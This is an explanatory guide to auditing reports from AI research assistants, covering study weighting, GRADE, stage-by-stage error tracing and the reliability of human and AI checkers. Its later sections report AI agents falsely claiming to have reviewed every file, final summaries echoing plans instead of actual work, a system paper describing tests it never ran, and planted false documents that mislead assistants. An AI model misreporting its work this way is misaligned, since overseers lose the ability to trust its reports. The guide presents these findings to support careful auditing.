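Grouping documents by study can change the balance of evidence. Suppose the 59 supporting documents in the invented pool describe 30 studies, while the 41 opposing documents describe 34. The average is 0.18 by document but (30 − 34) ÷ 64 = −0.06 by study. The training looked better by document partly because people wrote more documents about each study that supported it.

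Double counting can also happen within a study. Suppose one site compares a one-hour course and a three-day course with the same group of untrained workers. An analysis that enters the two comparisons as separate studies counts the untrained workers twice. Cochrane's mandatory standards for reviewers forbid this because it "increases precision spuriously", which means the result looks more certain than it is. The analyst can combine the two trained groups or analyse the two courses separately.

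### Why counting votes goes wrong

All the averages so far are a kind of vote count, because they give a study of 20 workers the same weight as a study of 20,000. They can reveal a lopsided selection of documents, but they can't show whether the training works or how large its effect is.

Another common method is to count how many studies found a statistically significant effect. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call this kind of vote counting "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*.

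Here is an invented case in which it fails. Five sites each assign 400 workers at random to the training and 400 to no training, and all five happen to get the same result:

| | Trained workers injured | Untrained workers injured | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 30 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 0.75 (0.48 to 1.18) | 0.21 |
| All five sites together | 150 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) | 0.005 |

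The risk ratio is the injury rate among trained workers divided by the rate among untrained workers. None of the five studies found a statistically significant effect, so a vote count is five to zero against the training. Pooling the studies gives a 25% reduction in the injury rate, which chance is unlikely to explain. Each study was too small to detect the effect alone, and counting votes means mistaking this for evidence that there is no effect. The opposite mistake is also possible if many small, favourable studies outnumber a few large ones that found no effect.

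If the manufacturer's report contains a phrase such as "most studies found no effect", the auditor should look for the size of the effect and its interval in each study. Pooling makes sense only if the studies measure roughly the same thing. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise reviewers to repeat the analysis with different choices wherever a choice might have affected the result. For example, the auditor could leave out the sites that replaced machinery in the year of the training and see whether the reduction remains.

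### Flawed, missing and false evidence

Pooling studies reduces the effect of chance but not of bias. In the invented audit, every study from the sites that changed their counting rules would show the same misleading fall in recorded injuries, and pooling them would give a narrower interval around the wrong answer. An archived edition of Cochrane's handbook says that consistent results from flawed studies deserve a weaker conclusion than consistent results from rigorous ones.

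Reviewers therefore assess each study's *risk of bias* with a structured set of questions. Standard tools include RoB 2 for randomised trials and ROBINS-I for studies that didn't assign people at random. The auditor can apply the right tool to the studies behind each serious claim, then check whether the report is appropriately cautious about the weak ones.

Some results never reach the collection, often because they were disappointing. Reviewers look for signs of this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. If the small studies mostly show large benefits, small studies with poor results may be missing, although small studies can also differ for other reasons. The manufacturer can check more directly by listing every site that ran the training and asking for the injury logs from any site that didn't write an evaluation.

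A journal may also retract a published study because it is seriously wrong. Copies saved before the retraction carry no warning, so the auditor should check the source of every serious claim against a database of retractions. If a source has been retracted, the auditor should reconsider the conclusion without it.

Other documents are false but nobody has withdrawn them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily such a document can mislead a research assistant. They ran 100 research tasks on two open-source assistants, each with three models. The assistants never endorsed the chosen false conclusion when they worked from their usual sources. With one misleading document available, they endorsed it in an average of 54.7% of reports. Adding more such documents made little difference. Their position in the search results also made little difference, so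 reversing the order probably wouldn't expose the problem.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five AI models with search access had all judged misleading. Three of those models also ran the assistants. These three could identify a false document when asked about it directly, but often accepted it in the middle of a long task.

Zhu and colleagues tried to protect one of the assistants by telling it to verify evidence and by having a second agent check the finished report. Used alone or together, these defences reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 15–62%. The documents were designed to be convincing, so the results don't show how often ordinary errors mislead an assistant. They are still a good reason to look for independent confirmation of any serious conclusion that depends on a single document.

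### Grading certainty with GRADE

Once the auditor has grouped the studies and judged their flaws, they can use GRADE, the standard method reviewers use to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies traditionally starts at low, although it can start at high if the reviewers have used ROBINS-I, which already accounts for the lack of random assignment.

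Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws that could distort their results.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies cover different people, programmes or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the interval is wide enough to include results that would lead to different decisions.
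- **Publication bias:** unfavourable results are probably missing.

They can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the amount of training.

Most of the evidence in the invented audit compares injuries before and after the training, so its certainty rating starts at low. The change in counting rules creates a serious risk of bias, which lowers the rating to very low. A fair summary would be that recorded injuries fell at many sites, but it is very uncertain whether the training caused this. Writing in the report that the training "significantly reduces injuries" would be too confident, even if every citation is accurate.

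Two careful people can disagree about whether a flaw is serious enough to lower the rating, so the auditor should write down the reason for each change. The manufacturer can then see which judgement the rating depends on.

### How well AI systems select and weigh studies

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI reports with published meta-analyses, which are reviews that combine results statistically. It used a shared collection of 140,585 article records and 86 test questions from Nature Portfolio journals. The AI systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 or GPT-5.4. They received each review's question, and most also received its rules for including studies.

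Finding the studies was easier than deciding which to include. The best search returned 91.7% of the reference articles, which are the articles in the collection that the original reviewers had included, but the final reports listed 51.2% of them at best. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the reference articles, it still listed just 48.0% of them. Many articles were therefore lost after the search, when the systems decided which to include. Some rejections may have been understandable, because GPT-5.4 saw only titles, dates and abstracts, and some of the inclusion rules can't be applied without the full text.

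Xie and colleagues also labelled the main conclusion of each review as positive, negative or mixed. Depending on the system, between 51.2% and 61.6% of the AI reports had the same label as the matching review. With only 86 questions, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the systems is unreliable.

Better coverage didn't reliably lead to better conclusions. As DeepSeek-V4-Pro's search improved, the share of reference articles in its reports rose from 45.4% to 51.2%, but the share of reports with the right direction fell from 59.3% to 51.2%. Another system, OpenDR, listed only 27.2% of the articles and also got the direction right 51.2% of the time. An auditor has to check coverage and the conclusion separately, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

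Two reviews can agree on the direction of an effect but differ enough on its size to matter. The automated review of AI persuasion by Taherinezhad and colleagues estimated a standardised effect of 0.143 in favour of AI-written messages (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the expert review estimated 0.020, which is close to no effect. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to which studies their system found. Differences in the extracted numbers may also have contributed, since the correlation between the two reviews was only 0.69 for the seven results they shared.

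Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two conclusions as broadly similar because the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work. But 0.20 is larger than the effect their system found, so an estimate of zero would also have counted as agreement. The manufacturer should base its tolerance on the smallest reduction in injuries that would make the training worth its cost.

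## Tracing an error to the stage that introduced it

The auditor has found ten faulty claims in the invented report, two single-source and eight joined, and knows that a decisive fact is missing. The manufacturer can repair this report by correcting the claims and adding the fact. But it also needs to know where each error began, so that it can decide what else to distrust or what to change before using the assistant again. If a note misreports a study, every sentence that relies on the note is suspect. If the note is right and the writer added something to it, the auditor can rewrite the sentence from the note. If the search never found the right document, improving the notes or the writing won't help.

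The same symptom can have different causes. Hirsch and colleagues found that citations supported only 28.5% of the claims in MS-Agent's reports and 7.1% of those from another open-source system, TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader but which a developer could convert into links. TrajectoryKit repeatedly attached made-up statistics to real sources, a problem that reformatting the citations would not fix.

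### Testing each stage against its own inputs

The method that Hirsch and colleagues published in August 2026 compares each stage's output only with the material that the stage received. It assumes that this material is correct, so no stage gets the blame for an error it inherited. The checker also has far less to read, often a few notes instead of hundreds of documents. For each sentence, a language model works through four tests and stops at the first failure:

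1. Find every *span* (an exact stretch of text) in the inputs that helps to support the sentence. If the spans together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Work out which citations belong to each span, remove the spans that have none, and test again. If the remaining spans don't support the sentence, the error is *reliance on uncited input*.
3. Look for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is an *uncited output*.
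4. Keep only the spans whose citations all appear with the sentence, and test once more. If these spans don't support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

If the sentence passes, the checker moves back to the stage that wrote the supporting spans and repeats the tests there. The trace ends when it reaches an error or an original document.

"Hallucination" here means including details that are missing from the writer's notes, even if the cited article discusses them. One sentence about food safety in Japan contained such details, only some of which were discussed in the article. They may have come from the model's training. An auditor who looked only at the article might have accepted them.

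The last test is stricter than an auditor may want. Suppose a note cites both passage A and the safety committee's minutes for the fall from 40 to 30 injuries, and the report cites only A. The test discards the note because the report doesn't cite the minutes. The report's sentence then fails unless another span supports it, even though A alone is enough. The rule makes sense for checking whether a system passes on all its citations, but it can overcount the claims that readers can't verify.

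### Tracing one sentence backwards

One of the faulty claims in the invented sample was "Training reduces workplace injuries by 30%". Suppose the assistant has the readers, aggregator and writer that Câmara and colleagues describe, and the auditor has each stage's output. All three stages cite the same evaluation.

| Stage (invented) | What it wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | "Training reduces workplace injuries by 30%." | Passes, because the mini-report makes the same claim |
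| Aggregator | "Training cuts injuries at work by 30%." | Hallucination, because the extract covers only hand injuries among new hires and gives no cause |
| Reader | "New hires at two plants had 30% fewer recorded hand injuries in the six months after the course than in the six months before it." | Not tested, because the trace has already stopped |

The remedy is to make the aggregator keep the population, the outcome and the period. Instructing the writer to be more careful would not help, because it repeated the mini-report accurately. The auditor should also recheck every other sentence that draws on the same mini-report.

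The method stops before the reader's extract, but the extract is worth checking too. The reader left out the end of the original passage, "although both counts were small". The extract would still pass, because the evaluation supports every word of it. These tests can therefore miss a warning that a stage drops, even though they catch what it adds.

The auditor traces an omission by working forwards from the source. The assistant opened the document whose appendix describes the change in counting rules, so the omission happened after the search. The auditor looks for the change in the reader's extracts, then in the mini-report. If it is missing from the extracts because the orchestrator asked only for injury counts, the orchestrator's instructions need to change, since the reader followed them.

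Hirsch and colleagues traced real errors in Nvidia's AI-Q through similar chains. In one, a search service's automatic answer included the claim that a US Space Force office would put tracking data into shared databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained that commitment. A researcher agent repeated the claim with links to the pages, and then the orchestrator did too, so the final report cited real articles for something they didn't contain.

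In another chain, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity, including commands that weren't in the cited manual. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague sentence about "managed capabilities". It kept the citation but removed the commands, which an expert might have recognized as false.

### Where errors began in three systems

AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit each wrote reports on 20 tasks. Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per component and task, and used GPT-5 mini to test them. The main components had these error rates:

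| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summarising one document at a time looks much safer, but the number of documents isn't the only difference between the systems compared. The 62.0% is for answers that a commercial search service wrote from the top three results for each query, while GPT-5 nano wrote MS-Agent's summaries and a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote TrajectoryKit's. The two single-document figures also differ in more than the model, because MS-Agent's summariser reads at most 50,000 characters of a page and TrajectoryKit's reads up to 200,000. A fairer test would give the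 same model one document and then three.

The researchers then traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, which ran on GPT-5.2, and 14.8% to the researcher agents, which ran on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. Yet the researcher agents' sentences had failed more than twice as often as the orchestrator's. One reason for the difference is that many notes never reach the final report. Another may be the stopping rule, because if the orchestrator drops the citation from a false note, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator without testing the note. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors where the orchestrator made the last mistake, and a perfect orchestrator might not have prevented all of them.

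About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. Citation errors are usually easier to repair because the auditor can often recover the missing source from the notes.

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to choose two changes to AI-Q, which they tested separately on 50 tasks. The first gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The second told it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and 69.6% with the second, with little change in the overall quality score. Each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so if the runs are treated as independent, the gain of 5 points is no larger than one standard error of the difference. All the versions answered the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a firmer result.

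The instruction may also have replaced some errors with others. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other kinds must have made up a larger share. Some sentences may have gained one citation but still lacked others they needed.

To check the method, two annotators labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method's label matched theirs exactly for 76% of the sentences, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 87%. Its supporting spans agreed with theirs for 75% of the relevant sentences. Tracing an error back through several stages requires finding the right spans at each one, so attributing an error to an early stage is less certain than attributing it to the last. The annotators took about ten minutes per sentence, so at that rate the auditor could trace the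 ten faulty claims through three stages by hand in about five hours.

### Errors in planning and searching

A sentence can pass all these tests in a report that answers the wrong question. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, classify errors across the whole run, including the planning:

| Type | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A claim lacks support in its cited sources | The assistant cites an attendance record for a fall in injuries |
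| Noise-induced | The assistant finds useful evidence and neglects it | It retrieves the forklift record but uses only the training evaluations |
| Intent | The plan misreads or ignores part of the question | The manufacturer asks about injuries and the assistant searches for test scores |
| Propagation | A later step builds on an earlier error | The assistant wrongly decides that the training works, then searches only for reasons why |

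One auditing method divides grounding errors into *fabrication* and *misattribution*. If the cited documents don't support a claim, the software searches everything else the assistant retrieved. The error is a misattribution if another retrieved document supports the claim, and a fabrication if none does.

The study first appeared in January 2026 and covered five commercial research agents and an open-source one from Salesforce. Salesforce's agent fabricated 10.6% of its claims and misattributed 21.4%, so about two-thirds of the claims with grounding errors had support somewhere in the material it retrieved. OpenAI's agent showed nearly the opposite pattern, fabricating 14.6% and misattributing 7.5%. Zhan and colleagues chose or altered the 100 queries to provoke errors, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

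Zhan and colleagues also found that errors in the first third of a run led to most of the later ones for OpenAI's and Gemini's agents. This result and the finding that most of AI-Q's errors began with the orchestrator could both be right, even about the same system. They seem to conflict, but one method identifies the earliest error in a chain and the other identifies the latest. Neither result fully establishes the cause. Zhan and colleagues link two false claims when one implies the other, but the assistant could have made the two mistakes separately.

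Some failures have little to do with the model's reasoning. In their October 2026 error analysis, Yu and colleagues separate *system-level* errors, such as a malformed search or a page that blocks software, from *task-level* errors, such as ignoring evidence. When MiroThinker-30B, an open model, took the BrowseComp test, blocked pages accounted for about a third of its steps with system-level errors. A person could download those pages and add them to the collection, but rewriting the model's instructions wouldn't unblock them.

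A run can contain many system-level errors and still produce a good answer. MiroThinker-30B had such errors in 72% of its steps on the GAIA test and still got 63% of the answers right. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had them, but it got 17% of the answers right. An assistant can recover from a failed search by trying another, so the auditor should look for errors that affected the answer.

Yu and colleagues compared two research systems on 100 tasks each. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's request in 51 tasks and made unsupported claims in 25. Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and made unsupported claims in 80. Repeating the original question just before the first system writes its report might reduce drift, and allowing the second to leave gaps might reduce unsupported claims. The systems differed in both software and model, so the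 study can't show which caused the difference in errors. GPT-5 also judged the errors, including those in its own reports.

### Finding the first error in a long log

Even with a complete log, the origin of an error may not be obvious. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts reviewed each run and marked the steps where an unsupported or mistaken judgement affected the path to the answer. They didn't count failed searches or abandoned guesses. Of the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained an error, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the process was sound.

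The researchers then asked AI models to find the errors in 1,000 of the runs, each divided into about 12 segments on average. When the models read the whole log, they identified the first faulty segment in 10% to 16% of runs, compared with roughly 8% for picking a segment at random. A more structured method did better by listing the claims the assistant had relied on, checking the evidence for each, and following the unsupported ones through the log. Its best result, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 24.1% overall but only 12.0% on the 400 harder runs. An auditor can use such a tool to decide where to look first, but shouldn't accept its answer without reading the log.

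Tracing accuracy also depends on what the log contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that full records improved it by up to 76% over records of only each agent's outputs. Without the inputs, an auditor can see that the aggregator wrote "30%" but can't tell whether it invented the number or copied it.

### When the product shows only the answer

Commercial products often provide only a partial log. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep Research* lists the records that come with an answer from its o3 and o4-mini research models, including searches, pages opened and code run, but not which facts the assistant took from each page. With storage turned on, OpenAI keeps the records for 30 days by default, so they may be gone by the time an auditor looks for them.

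Web interfaces also vary in how much of a run they show. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed runs from what each product displayed. Grok's interface showed no planning, so they couldn't score Grok for intent or propagation errors.

With only the answer and the collection, the auditor can still narrow down the possibilities:

- If another document supports a badly cited claim, the assistant may have mixed up its sources. It may also never have opened that document and have relied on its training.
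- If nothing in the collection supports the claim, the assistant may have invented it or found it elsewhere. The auditor can't tell which stage was responsible.
- If several sentences contain the same unusual mistake, they may share a faulty note. One careless writer could also have repeated its own error.
- If a relevant document is missing from the citations, the search may have missed it or a later stage may have ignored it.

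The auditor can investigate the last case by giving the assistant the missing document and asking the question again. If the new answer still ignores the evidence, poor searching is unlikely to be the only cause. If the answer uses the evidence, the search is the most likely cause, though using one document on its own is much easier than using it among 200. A rerun can't show what happened the first time, so the accurate entry in the audit report is often "origin unknown".

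An assistant's own account of what it did isn't enough to trace an error. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review sets of files and report how thoroughly they had done so. All the files in each set fitted within the models' working memory. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the model falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

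Runs with a false claim of complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The September 2026 study used only five tasks, three of them software reviews, and the researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so the rates may differ for research assistants. But if the manufacturer's assistant reports that it read all 200 documents, the auditor still needs the log to confirm it.

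An honest account can also be too short to trace an error from. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared AI agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, which may be reasonable for a summary but leaves out most of what an auditor would need. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done.

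Rasheed and colleagues describe a similar error in a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments. The plan called for tests with several settings. After later changes to the code, the system effectively tested only one, but its paper still described the broader test. Comparing the paper with the plan would not have revealed the error, which was visible only in the code and its results. An auditor should therefore give more weight to records the software made automatically, such as searches and opened pages, than to any plan, running commentary or summary the model wrote.

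## Measuring how far the checkers can be trusted

Every figure in an audit depends on whoever judged the claims or documents, and both people and AI judges make mistakes. An auditor can measure those mistakes by giving the checker cases where the right answer is already known. Two rates describe the result:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty claims that the checker flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of sound claims that the checker passes.

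A checker that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so neither rate means much alone. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) provide a real example in *LLMs as Assessors*. They asked three small models whether Wikipedia articles were relevant to a query and compared the answers with human judgements from 2009. Sensitivity here is the share of relevant articles that the model accepted, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it rejected.

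| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% |

The irrelevant articles were difficult cases that search systems had ranked in the top 100. Someone who looked only at sensitivity would choose Llama, which wrongly accepted 70% of these articles.

### Planting known faults

Suppose the assistant in the invented audit writes a second report for the manufacturer, also with 120 claims. Checking every claim by hand would take 30 hours at 15 minutes each, so the auditor wants to use an AI judge. The first audit left a supply of claims that people have already checked, and the auditor can use them to test the judge:

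1. Take 50 sound claims from the first report, 25 single-source and 25 joined, along with their passages.
2. Write a faulty copy of each. Distort the single-source claims, for example by dropping the population studied or turning "may" into "does". Add an invented link to the joined claims, such as "which led to".
3. Have a second person confirm that the originals are sound and the copies are faulty.
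4. Shuffle the 100 claims and give them to the judge one at a time, with the same instructions and the same amount of source text as in the real audit. A judge that sees only the opening of each source will reject sound claims.

Omissions, which AI judges are much worse at noticing, need the separate test with deleted facts. For the other two kinds of fault, suppose the judge gives these results:

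| Invented test | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 distortions | 24 | 1 |
| 25 invented links | 16 | 9 |
| 50 sound claims | 5 | 45 |

The judge catches 40 of the 50 planted faults, so its sensitivity is 80%. It wrongly flags 5 of the 50 sound claims, so its specificity is 90%. But its sensitivity varies widely by type of fault, from 96% for distortions to only 64% for invented links.

Human reviewers can take the same test. Each reviewer should see only one version of a claim, since a person would notice the pairs. Scattering the planted faults through ordinary work also helps, because people who know that half the claims are faulty will probably read more suspiciously than usual.

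### Correcting the count

The judge now flags 26 of the 120 claims in the second report. Some of these flags are false alarms, and some faults have no flag. If *p* is the true share of faulty claims, the judge should flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest:

> Share flagged = 0.80*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.10 + 0.70*p*

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

> *p* = (26/120 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 16.7%

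The corrected estimate is 20 faulty claims. As a check, the judge would flag 16 of those 20 and 10 of the 100 sound claims, for a total of 26 flagged claims. The correction estimates how many claims are faulty but doesn't show which ones. About 10 of the 26 flagged claims are probably sound, and about 4 of the 94 unflagged claims are probably faulty.

The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 36 faulty claims after allowing for chance in both the test and the report. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. The exact 95% interval for 5 in 50 runs from about 3% to 22%, and a 22% rate could by itself account for all 26 flags. Testing the judge on 200 sound claims instead of 50 would narrow the range to roughly 8 to 32, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%.

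The corrected estimate also depends on the mix of planted faults. In the first report, about two-thirds of the estimated faults were in joined claims. If the second report is similar, the judge's sensitivity on that report is closer to 75% than 80%, and the corrected estimate rises to about 22 claims.

A larger problem is that planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. Someone planting a fault usually changes one thing, and the change may clash with the rest of the sentence. A natural fault often develops as detail is gradually lost over several summaries, so the claim still reads smoothly and is partly true, like the natural errors that Qian and colleagues' checker missed. If the auditor's judge caught only 50% of natural faults, with the same rate of false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 35 faulty claims, not 20, and the report would be less accurate than the audit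 suggested.

The auditor can also test the judge on the ten natural faults from the first report. Ten is too few for a good estimate (if the judge caught 5, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 19% to 81%), but a poor result would be a useful warning. People found all ten faults, so the test can't measure how well the judge catches faults that people overlook.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

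Often nobody knows the right answers, and the auditor can only compare one checker with another. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks the 80 hand-checked claims from the first report without seeing the original verdicts:

| Invented comparison | Second reviewer: faulty | Second reviewer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: faulty | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| First reviewer: sound | 4 | 66 | 70 |
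| Total | 12 | 68 | 80 |

The reviewers agree on 74 of the 80 claims, or 92.5%. This sounds impressive, but both pass most claims, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. The chance that both would call a claim faulty is 10/80 × 12/80, and the chance that both would call it sound is 70/80 × 68/80. Together these come to 76.25%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

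> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
>
> κ = (0.925 − 0.7625) ÷ (1 − 0.7625) = 0.68

A negative kappa means that agreement is worse than chance. Kappa also depends on how common faults are. The AI judge above has a kappa of 0.70 against the right answers when half the claims are faulty. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.63 if one claim in six were faulty and 0.39 if one in twenty were. A lower kappa in one study than in another may therefore be due more to the share of faulty claims than to the judge. A high kappa between two checkers does not prove that either is accurate, because both can make the same mistakes.

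### Why stable rankings don't make one audit accurate

In the fourth TREC evaluation, two more assessors rejudged a sample of the documents for each topic to measure how much people disagree about relevance. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that their *overlap* with the original assessor was 0.42 and 0.49. Overlap is the number of documents that both people call relevant, divided by the number that at least one does. The sample overrepresented relevant documents, and correcting for this lowers the figures to about 0.30 and 0.35. The original assessor and one of the others still agreed on about 91% of all the documents, mainly because both rejected the same 87%. Their kappa works out at about 0.44.

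The evaluations can still be useful for comparing search systems. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that changing the assessor hardly changed how the systems ranked. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau in Voorhees's study was 0.938, so only about 3% of pairs switched order.

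*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a collection from 2019, which had shorter documents and less detailed questions. The overlap was only 0.15, yet tau was 0.897. However, some modern systems fell sharply in the new ranking. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on the same collection had fitted these systems to the original assessors' opinions.

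A ranking can stay the same despite this much disagreement because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and individual mistakes tend to average out over dozens of questions. Neither effect helps in an audit of a single report. Suppose a strict reviewer finds that 70%, 75% and 80% of the claims in three assistants' reports are supported, and a lenient one finds 85%, 90% and 95%. Both rank the assistants in the same order, but if the manufacturer requires 85%, every report fails with the strict reviewer and passes with the lenient one.

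### People and GPT-4o on citation support

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o on one of the main tasks in an audit, judging whether a cited passage gives full, partial or no support to a sentence. The comparison covered 45 sets of answers and 36 topics, but only the first citation in each sentence. For some topics the assessors judged support without seeing GPT-4o's label, and for others they saw the label first.

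| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa (calculated from the published counts) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" according to people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

When human assessors working from scratch labeled a pair as having no support, GPT-4o agreed only about 40% of the time. It called most of the other pairs partly supported. But some of these human labels were wrong. Another person rejudged a sample of 537 disagreements from both conditions without relying on either label. Among the pairs that assessors had judged from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time, and chose a different label for the rest.

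If this person was always right, the sample was typical, and the labels were correct whenever GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, GPT-4o would have mislabelled about 22% of all the pairs judged from scratch, and the assessors about 30%. One person's opinion isn't enough to show which was more accurate, but it is a good reason not to treat either set of labels as the truth.

The assessors and GPT-4o also made different kinds of mistakes. Assessors overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also gave partial credit when a passage was merely on the same theme as the claim, which is dangerous in an audit because bad citations are often on the right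 topic.

When Thakur and colleagues averaged each system's scores, the human and AI rankings were similar, with a tau above 0.79, but the scores for single answers often differed widely. Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern at TREC 2025 with a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. A developer comparing dozens of systems could reasonably use either judge, but these results don't show that either would score the manufacturer's report correctly.

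### The dispute over AI relevance judgements

Auditors might also want AI judges to decide which documents are relevant, since this takes so much reading. Researchers disagree about whether that is safe.

The best evidence in favour of AI grading comes from Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used UMBRELA, an open-source tool, to have GPT-4o grade passages for 77 sets of search results from TREC 2024. The AI grades ranked the systems in an order close to the one based on human judgements (tau = 0.89). Having people edit or filter the AI judgements brought no clear improvement, and the researchers concluded that AI could replace people for this purpose.

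Agreement on individual documents is lower. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and human assessors on five earlier test collections. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, describes a tau above 0.9 and a kappa of only 0.40 as typical of AI judges. People seem to do no better. The kappa between the two assessors at the fourth TREC was about 0.44, although the collections are too different for a close comparison.

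Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects on principle to using an AI judge's predictions as the answer key. Search systems also predict which documents are relevant, so this compares one system with another, and no system can score higher than the key. If a new system finds a relevant document that the judge rejects, it loses marks. Human answer keys have the same limit, but Soboroff considers human performance a better goal than an older model's performance. He would accept an AI judge that has more information than the systems it tests, such as human judgements on the same questions.

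In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues marked random documents from the combined search results as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst, because they had found documents that the others missed. An auditor who treats agreement among several assistants as proof would similarly penalise the only assistant that found a crucial maintenance record.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) challenged the 2024 results. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which means that the human and AI rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Some drop is natural, because systems with similar scores change places easily and people had judged only 27 topics. But one team had built its entry to score well with an AI judge, and it came 5th in the AI ranking and 28th in the human one.

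They then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The results improved by human standards, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search system, but it was no longer much use for evaluating one. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA judged them but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did, and the two rankings of the top five systems were closer to opposite than identical.

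Some of these objections matter less to the manufacturer because an audit isn't a competition between search systems, but leniency matters more. UMBRELA rated about two-thirds of the passages at TREC 2024 as at least related to the question, while human assessors did so for just under half. In the earlier sample of 300 unopened documents, 3 were relevant. A judge that found all 3 but wrongly accepted 5% of the others would report about 18 relevant documents. The auditor would then estimate that the assistant had missed 288 relevant documents instead of 48, and that its recall was 15% instead of 52%. When relevant documents are rare, a person should confirm each document the judge accepts.

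### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

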